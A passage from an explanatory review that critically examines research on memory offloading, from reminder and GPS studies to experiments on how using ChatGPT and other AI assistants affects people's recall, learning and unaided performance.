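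Every student went through both phases twice, once with reminders in the first phase and once without any. One round used the sorting task. In the other, students rated how attractive everyday things were and watched for words that began with a vowel or contained "ou". Fellers analysed data from 108 of the 130 students, leaving out those who did not finish, failed simple arithmetic checks or did the sorting badly.

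While the reminders lasted, students responded to 93 percent of the targets in bold, compared with about half of the targets they had to spot for themselves. In the second phase, they responded to only 24 percent of the kind that had previously come with reminders, compared with 39 percent when they had never had reminders. The effect size (d) was 0.36, after about six reminders, counting one in the practice round.

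| Reminders in the first phase | People | Second phase, never reminded | Second phase, formerly reminded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type for one of two rules | 108 | 39% | 24% |
| Bold type for two of four rules | 116 | 29% | 26% |
| Bold type for one of two rules, larger experiment | 109 | 39% | 24% |
| Bold type and an instruction, larger experiment | 123 | 37% | 27% |

The larger experiment is probably less independent than it looks, because its 280 students may well include the original 130. Nearly half of the 280 had the same bold reminders as before, and their averages almost exactly match those of the earlier students. Besides the 39 and 24 percent in the table, both sets of students spotted 93 percent of the reminded targets in the first phase. For the other kind of target, both spotted 46 percent in the reminder condition and 51 percent with no reminders. The dissertation mentions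 no overlap, but so many matches would be a surprising coincidence.

If so, the new evidence comes from the 123 students whose reminders also displayed "Press Spacebar Now" in large red letters. They did ten percentage points worse on formerly reminded targets. If their scores varied about as much as the earlier students' did, the effect size (d) is roughly 0.24, and a gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

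Setionago describes two experiments, but not the one with four rules, which found no reliable difference. Fellers suggests that the complicated instructions led students to keep watching for all four kinds of target themselves. A test at the end of the first phase gives this some support. When a target appeared without its expected reminder, students responded to it 22 percent of the time with four rules and 10 percent of the time with two. The explanation makes sense, because people who don't rely on a reminder still get the practice, but Fellers offered it only after seeing the result.

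### Missed practice or a lost skill

Former reminder users might have done worse in the second phase because they had missed the practice that unaided students got in the first. Alternatively, the reminders might have made them worse at spotting targets than they were at the start. Comparing their second-phase scores with unaided students' scores from the first phase, before anyone had practised much, could separate these possibilities.

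Suppose people without reminders spot 50 percent of the targets at first and 70 percent after practice. If former reminder users then spot 50 percent, they have missed the practice but have not got worse. If they spot 30 percent, missed practice can't be the whole explanation, because they are doing worse than beginners.

Setionago reports that former reminder users fell below this baseline and concludes that they had learned less. By the reasoning above, such a score would point to something worse than that. But the dissertation's figures don't support either conclusion, because students got worse even when they had never had reminders. In the smaller experiment, unaided students spotted 51 percent of targets in the first phase and between 35 and 39 percent in the second. The second phase was twice as long with the same number of targets, so targets came up half as often, and the students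 were probably getting tired. Their attention was already fading in the first phase. In the reminder condition, they spotted 56 percent of the first targets they had to find unaided and only 29 percent of the fifth. Former reminder users later spotted 24 percent, which is not far below that.

The experiments showed no gain from practice, although practice may have kept the unaided students from slipping further. A fairer baseline would be a third group that sorted words for the whole first phase with no targets to look for, then joined the others for the second phase, equally tired but unpractised. If former reminder users did as well as this group in the second phase, they would only have missed the practice. If they did worse, the reminders themselves would have done some harm, perhaps by getting students used to waiting for bold type.

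The comparison would also be misleading if the reminders stopped without warning. *Let it go*, a later paper on reminders, predicts that people who trust a reminder will think less about the task, and so do worse than people who never had one when the reminder unexpectedly fails to appear. Fellers avoided this problem in the second phase by telling students that the reminders had ended.

The students' scores on the other rule are better evidence about ability. In the smaller experiment, students in the reminder condition had always watched for one kind of target without reminders. In the second phase they spotted 35 percent of those targets, the same share as when they had no reminders at all. If reminders had weakened prospective memory in general, this score should have fallen too.

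The results with the red instruction are less reassuring. Students who had received reminders for other targets spotted 31 percent of the targets that had never come with reminders, compared with 40 percent when there had been no reminders for anything. But the gap had been wider in the first phase (41 percent against 59), while the reminders were still appearing, so it did not build up with use. Fellers suggests that students became complacent about the other task because the reminded one went so smoothly. A more direct test of ability would introduce a new rule in the second phase, such as pressing the space bar for animals, and compare how well former reminder users and other students followed it.

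Fellers describes an earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues that found a similar drop in a task involving timing instead of words. People had to press a key once a minute for 20 minutes, and for some of them a clock appeared five seconds before each minute was up. When everyone later did the task without the clock, those who had relied on it were less accurate.

Reminders can still be useful. Fellers also cites a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which text messages reminded patients to take medicine for high blood pressure, and their blood pressure improved. A nurse who sets an alarm for the four o'clock antibiotic may get less practice at remembering it, but her patient is more likely to get the drug.

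### Drivers who use satellite navigation

Researchers have better evidence about the effects of years of use for satellite navigation than for reminders. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They used interviews to estimate each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had the drivers find objects in two virtual mazes.

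In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, and the drivers saw them two at a time. One path in each pair had an object at the end. A driver could learn where the object lay in relation to the landmarks, or could memorise a turn, such as going left when they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that someone who had memorised turns would often go the wrong way. The other maze had eight paths. Afterwards, the drivers drew a map of it and explained how they had found the objects.

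Drivers with more hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on five of the 11 measures. They made more mistakes the first time the paths were paired differently, drew poorer maps, relied less on landmarks, and used and noticed fewer of them. The correlations ranged from −0.20 to −0.26. At −0.22, differences in GPS use account for about 5 percent of the differences in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed tests. On a two-tailed test with 50 people, a correlation usually has to be at least about 0.28 in size to count as reliable, and all five were smaller.

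Heavy GPS users learned where the objects were about as quickly as everyone else. The main difference seems to be that they learned the route as a series of turns, which is also how people follow a GPS. Someone could solve the eight-path maze without landmarks, so a driver who then drew a poor map may have had no reason to learn the layout. Dahmani and Bohbot looked separately at the 17 drivers who had used landmarks in the maze. Among them, heavy GPS users noticed fewer landmarks but did not differ reliably on any other measure.

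About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back, which they had not planned when the study began, and only 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for the second time the paths changed partners. With only 13 people, however, one or two unusual drivers can produce a large correlation. The results also do not match the earlier ones well. Among the original 50 drivers, GPS use correlated with mistakes the first time the paths changed partners and hardly at all with mistakes the second time (−0.22 and −0.08). In the follow-up, the correlation for the first change was close to zero. The results for map drawing and landmark use were more consistent, since both correlated with GPS use in both parts of the study.

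The 13 drivers also took standard tests on both occasions, including a memory test for a list of words, and their scores did not reliably change. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest decline, but nothing in the study suggests that GPS affects memory for anything except places.

People who get lost easily may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by having the drivers rate their own sense of direction on a questionnaire. The ratings had almost no correlation with lifetime GPS use (0.07), so they concluded that heavy users had not turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction.

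This check is weak because the ratings were a poor measure of how well people navigated. They did not correlate with any measure in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes when the paths were paired differently. A driver who rates her sense of direction as average could still get lost more often than her friends and use GPS for that reason. Drivers who felt dependent on their GPS did rate their sense of direction much lower (−0.58).

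In the follow-up, the plausible range for the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rated sense of direction ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the check could exclude almost nothing. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up, but the paper's title states the causal claim without that caution. With a larger group, they could have checked whether drivers who navigated badly at the first session went on to use GPS more.

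There is better evidence that people learn less about a particular route when they follow GPS. In an experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot cite, people who walked six routes with GPS later drew them less accurately than people whom an experimenter had first guided along them. There is less evidence about people's ability to navigate unaided. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) noted in *How is GPS used?* that little research had examined whether GPS use is related to this ability. Laura Miola and colleagues have conducted a meta-analysis of GPS use and navigation, but the University of Padua's *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* still describes the effects as debated. Averaging many studies gives a more precise estimate of a correlation, but it doesn't show whether GPS caused the poor navigation or poor navigators chose GPS.

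### Frequent internet users with better memories

*Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* (2024) analysed data from 36,542 people, with an average age of about 47, in Understanding Society, a British household survey. They tried to recall a list of words straight away and again after a delay. This tests episodic memory, which is memory for events a person has experienced, including having heard a particular word a few minutes ago. Frequent internet users tended to do better, the opposite of what we would expect if relying on outside information steadily weakened memory.

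*Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* found that frequent internet users recalled more words, and that daily users did best on the immediate test. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, education, marital status and where people lived, but it was small. How often people went online accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in immediate recall and 2 percent in delayed recall.

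The paper presents the result as support for the "use it, or lose it" theory and for the idea that the internet is a form of transactive memory. The link with transactive memory is hard to see, because recalling words from a list doesn't require knowing where to find anything. It is also unclear how much these people used the internet as a memory aid, because someone who watches films online all evening counts as a frequent user, as does someone who looks up every fact she needs.

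A more serious problem is selection, meaning that the people who become frequent users would have done better on the test anyway. An accountant may be online all day for her job, which she may have got partly because she had a good memory at school. Adjusting for education and income removes only some of this difference, since two people with the same degree and salary can have very different memories.

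Reverse causation could produce the same result if people's memory affects how much they use the internet. A retiree who keeps forgetting her passwords may stop going online, and a survey would then count her as an infrequent user with a poor memory. Raichur, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *Age-Cohort Differences in Longitudinal Associations Between the Rate of Internet Use*, note that surveys of older adults find less internet use among people with more memory difficulties. Among the 15,703 Americans aged 51 and over whom they studied, internet use rose from 30 percent in 2002 to 53 percent in 2016. Many of these people therefore took up the internet late in life, when memory trouble could easily have influenced who did.

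The same two problems affect the GPS study, but they probably bias its results in the opposite direction. People with good memories may find the internet easier to use, which would make it look beneficial, whereas people who navigate badly have more reason to use GPS, which would make it look harmful. Both sets of correlations could therefore appear even if neither technology affected anyone's abilities.

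Following people over time provides somewhat stronger evidence. *Educational Heterogeneity in the Relationship Between Internet Use and Episodic Memory* took account of older adults' initial word recall so that it could compare internet users with similar non-users. Among women, internet users still had better delayed recall, and the link was stronger for those who had not completed elementary school. This makes it less likely that users did better only because they began with better memories. But other differences, such as better health or more friends, might both keep people online and protect their memories.

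Studies of dementia have a similar difficulty. PsyPost's *Older adults who regularly use the internet have half the risk* (2023), on research by Gawon Cho and colleagues, explains that most earlier studies followed people only briefly or not at all, so they could not show whether internet use preserved people's abilities or more able people were more likely to go online. But dementia usually develops for years before diagnosis, and early symptoms could make someone stop using the internet well before then.

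*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets the GPS findings against a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin. Across its 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That is a good reason to doubt that everyday technology causes widespread mental decline in older people. It is weaker evidence about offloading, because "technology use" includes video calls and learning to work a new phone, which may exercise memory more than they reduce the need for it.

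A survey comparing the memories of people who use AI assistants daily with those of people who never do would have the same weaknesses, and it would be hard to predict which way they would distort the result. Students who struggle to remember their coursework might use chatbots more than their classmates do, but lawyers and doctors, who needed good memories to qualify, might also use them more than most people.

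## Remembering what was studied or written with ChatGPT

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot avoids the main weakness of surveys, in which people choose for themselves whether to use one. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned half of 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a talk with ChatGPT and the other half to prepare one without it. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5 percent for the other group. The experiments on saved facts and word lists, by contrast, tested people in the same session.

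### A talk and a surprise test

Barcaui randomly assigned each student a topic in artificial intelligence, from a set that included methods, applications and ethics. The students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk. The 60 in the ChatGPT group could use it largely as they liked, for instance to explain a concept, suggest an example or organise the talk. The other 60 could use textbooks, course notes, library databases and ordinary web search, but no chatbots. Each student spoke to a group of eight to ten classmates. Barcaui later invited them all to a follow-up session without telling them its purpose, and presented the 20 multiple-choice questions as a test of general knowledge.

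Only 85 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other group. The groups differed by about two questions out of 20, a d of 0.68 with a plausible range of 0.24 to 1.12, so the true effect could be fairly small or very large. Nearly equal numbers dropped out of each group, but the kinds of students who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

Nobody checked whether the second group avoided chatbots. About three in five of its members had used ChatGPT or similar tools frequently before the study, and some may have kept using them. That would have made the two groups more alike and probably reduced the difference between them, so it doesn't explain the result.

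A more serious problem is that each student prepared only one topic, while the test covered all the topics equally. If there were ten topics, for example, only two of the 20 questions would have been about a student's own. Preparing that topic with ChatGPT could then have lowered a student's score by at most two correct answers, yet the groups differed by 2.2. The rest of the gap would have to come from topics that students had heard classmates present, read about or already known about.

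This could happen because a student working through a textbook chapter on neural networks may also read about neighbouring topics, whereas one who asks ChatGPT for a talk on neural networks gets only that. But the groups may also have differed in what they knew before the study, and Barcaui reports no comparison of their earlier knowledge. The gap was larger for technical questions (d = 0.92) than for those on ethics and society (d = 0.45). Barcaui treats this as a sign that AI does most harm where the material is hardest, but the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

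### Learning less or forgetting faster

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster. The paper plots a forgetting curve for each group, and the ChatGPT users' curve is steeper. Both curves start at 100 percent on the day the students finished learning, but nobody tested the students that day. Barcaui describes the curves as illustrations but counts the steeper one as strong support for the prediction that ChatGPT users would forget faster.

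Students are very unlikely to have started at 100 percent, since they had prepared only one of the topics on the test. If the ChatGPT users would have scored 70 percent on the day of their talks and the others 81 percent, then each group would have lost 12.5 percentage points by the time of the test, and the whole difference would have come from the ChatGPT users learning less in the first place. Other starting scores would mean that the ChatGPT users forgot faster than the others, or more slowly. The test scores from day 45 are consistent with all of these possibilities.

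The trial could not detect a loss of ability either, because the test came without warning. The only hint about long-term use comes from a question about students' experience with AI before the study. Students with more experience did slightly better on the test, but the correlation of 0.18 could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that heavy use is harmless, because students had chosen their own habits and the scale combined chatbot use with technical knowledge.

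Barcaui cites the 2011 experiments and suggests that students who use ChatGPT could end up remembering where to find information instead of the information itself. The trial did not test this, because nobody asked the students where they would look for an answer.

### The missing hours of study

The ChatGPT users reported spending an average of 3.2 hours on the task, and the other students reported 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted the scores for this difference, the gap shrank from 1.10 to 0.65 points out of ten but remained statistically significant. Barcaui concludes that AI does harm "beyond mere time spent".

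Adjusting for study time can't establish that. Adjustment makes sense for something fixed before the experiment, such as age, but the students' study time came afterwards and ChatGPT presumably changed it. The adjusted scores compare the two groups as if everyone had studied for about four and a half hours, which few students in either group did. A ChatGPT user who studied that long was unusually persistent or found the topic hard, while a student without ChatGPT who stopped at that point may have been quick or bored. Random assignment doesn't make these two kinds of student comparable.

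As in Melumad and Yun's experiments, the shorter study time is part of the chatbot's effect, so a university deciding whether to let students use ChatGPT should consider the full gap of 11 percentage points. Only an experiment that fixes study time could show whether students learn less from an hour with ChatGPT than from an hour with a textbook.

The adjustment also has numerical problems. Barcaui's averages and spreads for study time imply a test statistic of about 10.9, but the paper reports 4.92. Whichever is right, the published figures imply a plausible range for the adjusted gap that includes zero, while the paper reports a range of 0.19 to 1.11.

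The simplest comparison in the paper still holds. Barcaui randomly assigned students to use ChatGPT or work without it, and among those who came back for the test, the ChatGPT users scored lower. They probably learned less, possibly because they spent 45 percent less time on the task.

### Quoting an essay minutes after writing it

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, has had far more publicity, mostly for its recordings of brain activity, but it also included a small test of memory. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. After each session, the researchers interviewed them and asked them to quote from what they had just written. The ChatGPT users were significantly worse at this than either of the other groups.

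Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* called it unsurprising that people who wrote unaided could quote their essays better. They had chosen the words themselves, while at least some of the ChatGPT users were trying to quote sentences ChatGPT had written. Someone who signs a letter drafted by an assistant would probably struggle to quote it too, and that wouldn't be evidence that her memory was failing. A test of memory itself would have given all three groups the same unfamiliar passage to learn.

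The search engine group's result supports this reading. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a published critique by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), points out that these people also relied on an outside tool, yet quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools. They still had to write their own sentences. If handing work to a machine harmed memory in general, they should have done somewhat worse than the group with no tools.

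Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence is a good measure of learning. A student might forget her exact words and still explain her argument. The study's researchers did ask participants about their arguments, a more informative test, but did not report the answers. They also did not explain in enough detail how they matched a remembered quotation to the essay. ChatGPT's sentences may also have been harder to repeat because they were more complicated than those people write themselves.

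In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions, so those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had been writing unaided used it. It is unclear from the results whether earlier reliance on ChatGPT made recall worse. Kosmyna and colleagues state in their summary that the people who switched to ChatGPT had better recall. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper's results section reports the reverse for correct quoting, with higher scores for the people who stopped using ChatGPT.

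Even consistent figures would be hard to interpret. People in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already written about, and no group kept the same tool. The former ChatGPT users might have quoted their essays well because they were now writing their own sentences, or because they already knew the topic. They might also have quoted them even better if they had never used ChatGPT, but comparing them with people who had just started using it could not show this.

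Stanković and colleagues calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, describes the work as preliminary and lists the long-term effects of such tools on memory as a subject for future studies. The paper's subtitle uses a stronger phrase, "accumulation of cognitive debt".

### Forgetting which ideas came from AI

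People can remember a piece of work and still forget who did it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. Participants came up with five short ideas for solving each problem, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so each person produced some solutions alone, some entirely with AI, and some with AI for only the idea or only the sentence.

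About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether the idea and the wording had been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first. The percentages below are estimates for a typical participant.

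| Idea | Sentence | Remembered the solution | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Own | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| Own | AI | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% | 89% |

People remembered most of their solutions, whether they or the AI had produced them, but they forgot more of those made entirely with AI. The experiment exaggerated the contrast between working with and without the chatbot, because people who had it were required to paste its words into the answer box and could edit them only by deleting. Many people who write with AI rephrase its output, which may help them remember it.

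Participants were much worse at remembering where an idea had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 38 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time, so something must have misled them.

The most likely explanation is that participants judged who had come up with an idea by the style of the sentence. The second session showed them their sentences but not the original ideas, and 58 percent mentioned using style or similar clues. Someone who recognised her own style could easily assume that the idea had been hers as well. If she always identified the writer of the sentence correctly and credited the same source with the idea, she would be right whenever the two sources matched and wrong whenever they differed. The real scores show a milder version of this pattern, so the 79 percent for solutions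 made entirely with AI may owe more to style than to memory.

A statistical model of the answers supports the same conclusion. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people remembered, rather than guessed, the source of the idea for only 39 percent of the solutions they recognised, and the source of the wording for 62 percent. The rest of their correct answers came from guessing. The model did not fit every feature of the data, so these figures are rough averages.

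People were much less accurate about the source of an idea when they had written up the chatbot's idea than when they had done everything themselves, but only slightly less confident. Their accuracy fell from 92 to 38 percent, while their confidence fell from 85 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Remembering that an idea came from ChatGPT differs from the memory involved in the Google effect, which is remembering how to find a fact again, such as by looking in a certain folder or asking ChatGPT. A person can have either memory without the other. A nurse may know that an assistant can explain a drug interaction, yet believe that the explanation in her notes from last month was her own work. Zindulka and colleagues did not ask anyone where to find something, so their results neither support nor undermine the claim that people remember locations better than facts.

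Forgetting where an idea came from can itself still do harm. If the nurse thinks she worked out the explanation herself from the handbook, she has less reason to check it for an AI's mistakes. Students and lawyers who must declare, sometimes months later, which parts of a document came from AI can't rely on memory to do it accurately.

### Making up one's own memory aids

ChatGPT users in Barcaui's trial studied for less time. In *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?*, Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026) of the University of Guelph in Canada controlled study time directly. They asked people to learn random five-letter acronyms using mnemonics (phrases or other memory aids). People made up their own mnemonics for some acronyms and typed out ones written by ChatGPT for the others.

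People did worse with ChatGPT's mnemonics than with their own, in tests of both recognition and cued recall. In the first experiment they worked at their own pace, so they could have spent longer on the acronyms for which they had to make up a mnemonic. In the second they had equal time for both kinds, and the difference remained. At least in this task, then, spending less time did not fully explain the deficit.

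As in the third of the 2011 experiments, the difference can't reflect a weaker ability to remember, because each person studied both kinds of acronym. Psychologists call this kind of difference the generation effect. People usually remember material better when they have produced it than when they have only read it.

The effect is much older than ChatGPT, and mnemonics from a friend or a textbook might have worked no better than ChatGPT's. The conference abstract describes no such comparison. It also doesn't mention any acronyms that people studied without a mnemonic, so ChatGPT's phrases may have been better than no mnemonic. It gives neither the scores nor the number of participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

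### Starting with or without the chatbot

Another way to keep people working is to delay their access to the chatbot. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a settlement offered by a company that had polluted the local water. Participants could draw on seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a campaign pamphlet and a leaked estimate of the cleanup cost.

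Some participants could ask a chatbot about the documents throughout the task. Others could use it only during the first or last third, or not at all. Half of all participants had ten minutes for the task and half had 30. Afterwards, they summarised the main idea of as many documents as they could remember without cues. The table shows the average number of documents recalled, counting each partly correct summary as half.

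| When people had the chatbot | Recalled after 10 minutes | Recalled after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.11 | 2.99 |
| Last third only | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| First third only | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 1.85 | 2.03 |

When given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than people who never had it (d ≈ 0.6). No other difference between two groups was statistically significant. The ranking of the other groups suggests that starting without the chatbot is better for recall, but people who had it only at the end did not recall reliably more than people who had it only at the beginning.

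Everyone had to stay on the task until the time ran out, so the chatbot users could not finish early as Barcaui's students could. Unaided people with 30 minutes looked at many more documents while writing than unaided people with ten, but the extra time made little difference for those who had the chatbot from the start. They may have recalled less because they had read less of the originals. That would mean they had learned less, and the memory test came shortly after the essay, which left little time for forgetting.

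The chatbot users had still taken in some of what the documents said. When Zhi and colleagues asked people to judge eight factual statements as right or wrong, those who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes scored 59 percent and those who never had it scored 58. People may learn enough from a chatbot's answers to judge such a statement without being able to say which argument came from which document. Like other recognition tests, this one could also miss a real difference in memory.

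With ten minutes, the groups recalled about equally little. The gap between people who had the chatbot throughout and people who never had it was 0.26 documents with ten minutes and 0.96 with 30. This may mean that a chatbot affects memory only when people would otherwise have had time to read properly, but the evidence is thin, because the published margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the difference between the two gaps.

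The conditions that helped recall did not always improve the essay. Among people with ten minutes, those who had the chatbot in the first third wrote the best essays and those who had it in the last third wrote the worst. With 30 minutes, people who got it only at the end wrote essays as good as those of people who never had it, and with less one-sided arguments. A councillor with a meeting in ten minutes might sensibly ask the chatbot first and accept that she will remember little of the documents.

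In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) left the chatbot available from the start and tried to make people think before it wrote anything. Each of 297 workers wrote two briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day working week and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half of them saw panels prompting them to specify their aim, their reader and the structure they wanted before the assistant produced a draft.

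The researchers found some evidence that, three days later, people who had used the panels were better at remembering what they had written about. The test was very easy, because people only had to name the topic of each brief, and the researchers also accepted the topic of the other brief as correct. Only 159 people returned to take it. Panel users had also spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, so the extra time could explain their better recall just as well as the planning could. Everyone wrote with AI, so the experiment could not show whether either group remembered less than people who had written the briefs themselves.

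## Unaided performance after AI help is removed

People who solve problems with an AI assistant often do worse once it is gone. They may have lost skill, missed practice that other people got, or become less willing to make the effort. Fellers had trouble separating the effects of missed practice from those of lost skill when reminders stopped, and experimenters who take away a chatbot face the same difficulty.

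### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) reports that people who lost access to an AI assistant solved about 20 percent fewer problems than people who had never had it, and skipped twice as many. The figures come from the first of three online experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026).

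In that experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. During the first 12, a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did the last three problems alone. They had told the AI group that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

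The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, who first did three easy problems unaided. In the third, 201 people answered five reading comprehension questions with or without the assistant, then three more without it. The table shows how people did on the final three questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
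|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the gap between the groups. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so the AI group kept nearly all of its weaker members. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 percent. That assumption is extreme, but most of them had presumably solved at most two of the first 12.

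Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and in the second experiment they excluded people based on the problems they did before anyone had the assistant. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (d = 0.20), and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The better estimate for fractions is therefore that the AI group solved about 8 percent fewer problems than the control group.

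### What a skipped problem means

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, so the solve rate partly reflects how willing people were to try. Someone who skips (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) may know how to solve it but not want to. Participants had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their answers.

In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, and the control group about 83 percent. The true gap is four points if people would have done as well on the skipped problems as on the rest, and six if they would have got all the skipped ones wrong. Skipping therefore accounts for only part of the gap. But effort affects attempted problems too, since someone who is fed up may type a guess instead of skipping. Other people may skip because they have forgotten how to divide fractions, although Liu and colleagues treat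 skipping as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability.

Missed practice probably also contributed. The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems without the assistant, and had seen the solution whenever they got one wrong. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier one. Someone who had typed "answer?" to the assistant the first time would have learned much less from that problem.

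Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading result, because answering questions about esports and asteroids is unlikely to help much with a question about bus lanes. The AI group skipped 8 percent of the final reading questions, compared with 1 percent for the control group. Liu and colleagues counted any answer within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The higher skip rate looks more like impatience than a sudden loss of reading ability.

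In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, and these people solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, and those who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 percent. These groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but they could still have differed in other ways because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 non-users had much the same experience as the control group but scored 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers scored 12 points below the control group, and differences in ability or determination could explain some of that gap too.

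They also scored 11 points lower than on their own pretest, but this may not reflect a loss of ability, because the final problems were harder. The pretest problems took one step each, while two of the final three took more. The control group scored about the same on both sets, presumably because practice made up for the extra difficulty. People who had not practised would naturally do worse. Everyone took the final test as soon as the assistant was removed, so it is also unclear whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

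### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers knew Trio beforehand, which avoided much of the ambiguity about lost ability. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o. The developers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

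Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average quiz scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is substantial either way (d = 0.74). The AI group did not finish reliably faster.

The developers couldn't have lost knowledge of Trio, so those with the assistant must have learned less. The recordings suggest this was because they got less practice at fixing errors. A typical developer with AI ran into one error, while a typical developer without it ran into three and had to fix them. The gap in quiz scores was largest for questions about finding faults in code, the skill that the developers without AI had practised most.

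Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
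| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The developers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the control group and were almost as quick as those who had the assistant write everything. Each group had only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or had better background knowledge. The scores did not simply rise with time spent, since the slowest group did worst. Developers who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, so copying something out may teach people little if they don't think about it.

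In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on their first recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked the screen recordings. Participants in the online experiments with fractions could also have cheated, and cheating by either group would have distorted the comparison.

Skill loss is more plausible in people who already have a skill than in those still learning it. Liu and colleagues cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which Budzyń and colleagues warn of a risk of deskilling after exposure to AI. But the study was observational, and examining images of the bowel depends more on trained perception than on recalling facts.

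### Finding errors in one's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November 2026, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program without AI and another with a chatbot. For a third task, the participants only read a description of what the program should do. The researchers then planted errors in the two finished programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them without help. The participants had not known that they would have to look for errors.

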